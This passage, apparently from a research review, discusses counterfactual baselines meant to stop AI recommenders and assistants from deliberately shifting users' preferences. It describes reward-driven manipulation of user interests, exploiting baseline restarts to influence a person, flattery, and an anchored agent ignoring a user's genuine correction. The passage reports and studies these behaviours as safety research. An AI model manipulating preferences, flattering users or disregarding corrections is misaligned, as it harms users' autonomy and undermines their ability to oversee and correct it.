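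Farquhar and colleagues tested their approach on the news recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues built. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommenders earn loyalty by giving good service. In the outer loop that copied the best recommenders, they replaced users' actual interests with one of three baselines: their initial interests, their interests under a random recommender, or a simple rule that slowly increased each user's interest in their favourite topic.

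All three slowed the drift in users' interests over 100 repetitions, with little effect on accuracy or loyalty. The random-recommender baseline worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping, a remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues, looked good early on but led to more drift in the end because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

Interests still drifted. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even a completely random recommender changed them, and an accurate one changed them faster by showing each user the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world *stable* if actions that are not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and they say that such an environment is not stable. They compare stability to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Removing the incentive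 makes an AI safe only if people are stable in this sense, which is hard to prove, though a single bad example can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions.

### Estimating a life that nobody lived

Once a person has used an AI, nobody can observe what they would have wanted without it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment cannot measure the effects their method requires. Suppose a user reads a recommended article today. Reading it affects both her interests tomorrow and how much she enjoys tomorrow's recommendations. To isolate the second effect, the same user would have to have read the article for one effect and not have read it for the other. A simulation can do this, but a trial with real people requires further assumptions.

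A company can still measure part of the baseline by randomly assigning some users to the safe policy and tracking their preferences. It can use this holdout group to estimate the probabilities in the natural-shifts formula, which describe a population, not one person. To estimate a share of around 30% to within three percentage points, the company would need about 900 people, and about another 900 for each subgroup it wanted to treat separately. It could also ask people in the holdout group to judge samples of what the AI shows similar users. Their judgments would approximate the score the formula requires.

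The group given the safe policy would also have weaknesses. Some members would leave because the policy is dull, and those who stayed might not be typical. Others would hear about the AI's recommendations from friends, so the AI could still influence them. An average also cannot reveal an AI that persuades some people to adopt a belief and an equal number to abandon it, because the changes cancel out.

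### Choosing the safe policy

In the grid experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the default policy was to visit the mother. If they had made visiting the father the default, his answer would have counted as correct, and the agent still could not have influenced it. A counterfactual anchor therefore prevents the AI from choosing the standard, but the designer still chooses it by setting the default policy.

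Random selection isn't a neutral policy for a recommender, because it depends on what people have uploaded. If 70% of the videos on a site are sensational, a random recommender mostly shows sensational videos, and users may develop a taste for them. For a therapy chatbot, the safe policy could be no conversation at all, a list of helplines, or a session with a human therapist, and Charlie would end up wanting different things under each.

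A designer can rely less on any single baseline by using several and checking where they disagree. In the news simulation, three quite different baselines had similar effects. If the baselines disagree widely, or if nobody can say what inaction would mean, Carroll and colleagues would take that as a reason for more caution about the AI's influence.

### When ordinary life includes the AI

The estimate gets worse the longer someone uses the system. If a model of natural drift is wrong by 0.01 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, the anchor is off by 0.12 after a year and by 0.60 after five years. Comparison groups also shrink. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants again, very few had never used a language model. A person's job, schooling and friendships may also come to depend on such systems, in which case a version of them who had never used one would barely be the same person.

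The designer could instead compare the AI with its competitors, which is easier to test. But if every assistant flatters its users, one that flatters them as much as the others do would show no deviation.

Another remedy is to restart the baseline every so often from the person's actual preferences. This keeps the error small, but it can bring back the incentive to shift those preferences before a restart. If the effect of each exposure lasts one step, Bob has recovered by the step after the restart, so the AI gains 90 points and loses 110 by influencing him just beforehand. If one exposure changes him for good, he remains a believer in the new baseline, and with ten steps between restarts the AI gains 790 points, the same as when it knows the date of a scheduled question.

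### Changes the AI helped to bring about

Without her AI trainer, Diana would have stayed tired on the couch. The natural-shifts objective therefore uses the scores she would give when tired, and the trainer leaves her on the couch. Similarly, if a tutor gets a pupil interested in history, the objective still scores the tutor as if the pupil had never become interested. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving up on helping people improve on what they would have done anyway.

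One reply is to include some help in the safe policy. If that policy answers factual questions accurately, Alice's new diet counts as her own even though she learned about nutrition from the AI. The designer then has to decide in advance which kinds of help are proper, and the anchor still discounts good influences nobody thought of.

Carroll and colleagues suggest using inaction as a minimum standard instead. Their rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This permits influence that all of those versions welcome. But natural Bob and tired Diana both object to the first nudge, so in their cases only inaction passes. The rule helps when the possible versions of a person mostly agree.

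### Ignoring what the person says now

Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a counterfactual anchor may also ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. This is especially likely when the user is complaining about the AI itself. Suppose an assistant sends messages at night and its user tells it to stop. Under a safe policy of doing nothing, it would have sent no messages and the user would not have complained, so an agent that learns only from corrections it would have received under that policy would ignore the request.

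Everitt and colleagues would let the user change the learning process, for example by switching it to follow the current reward function. The agent would plan as if nobody will ever do this, so it would have no reason to encourage or prevent it. This lets the user abandon the original anchor, but it also weakens the guarantee. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Even an agent with no incentive to affect the switch could influence Bob as a side effect, and Bob could then use the switch to make his new preferences the anchor.
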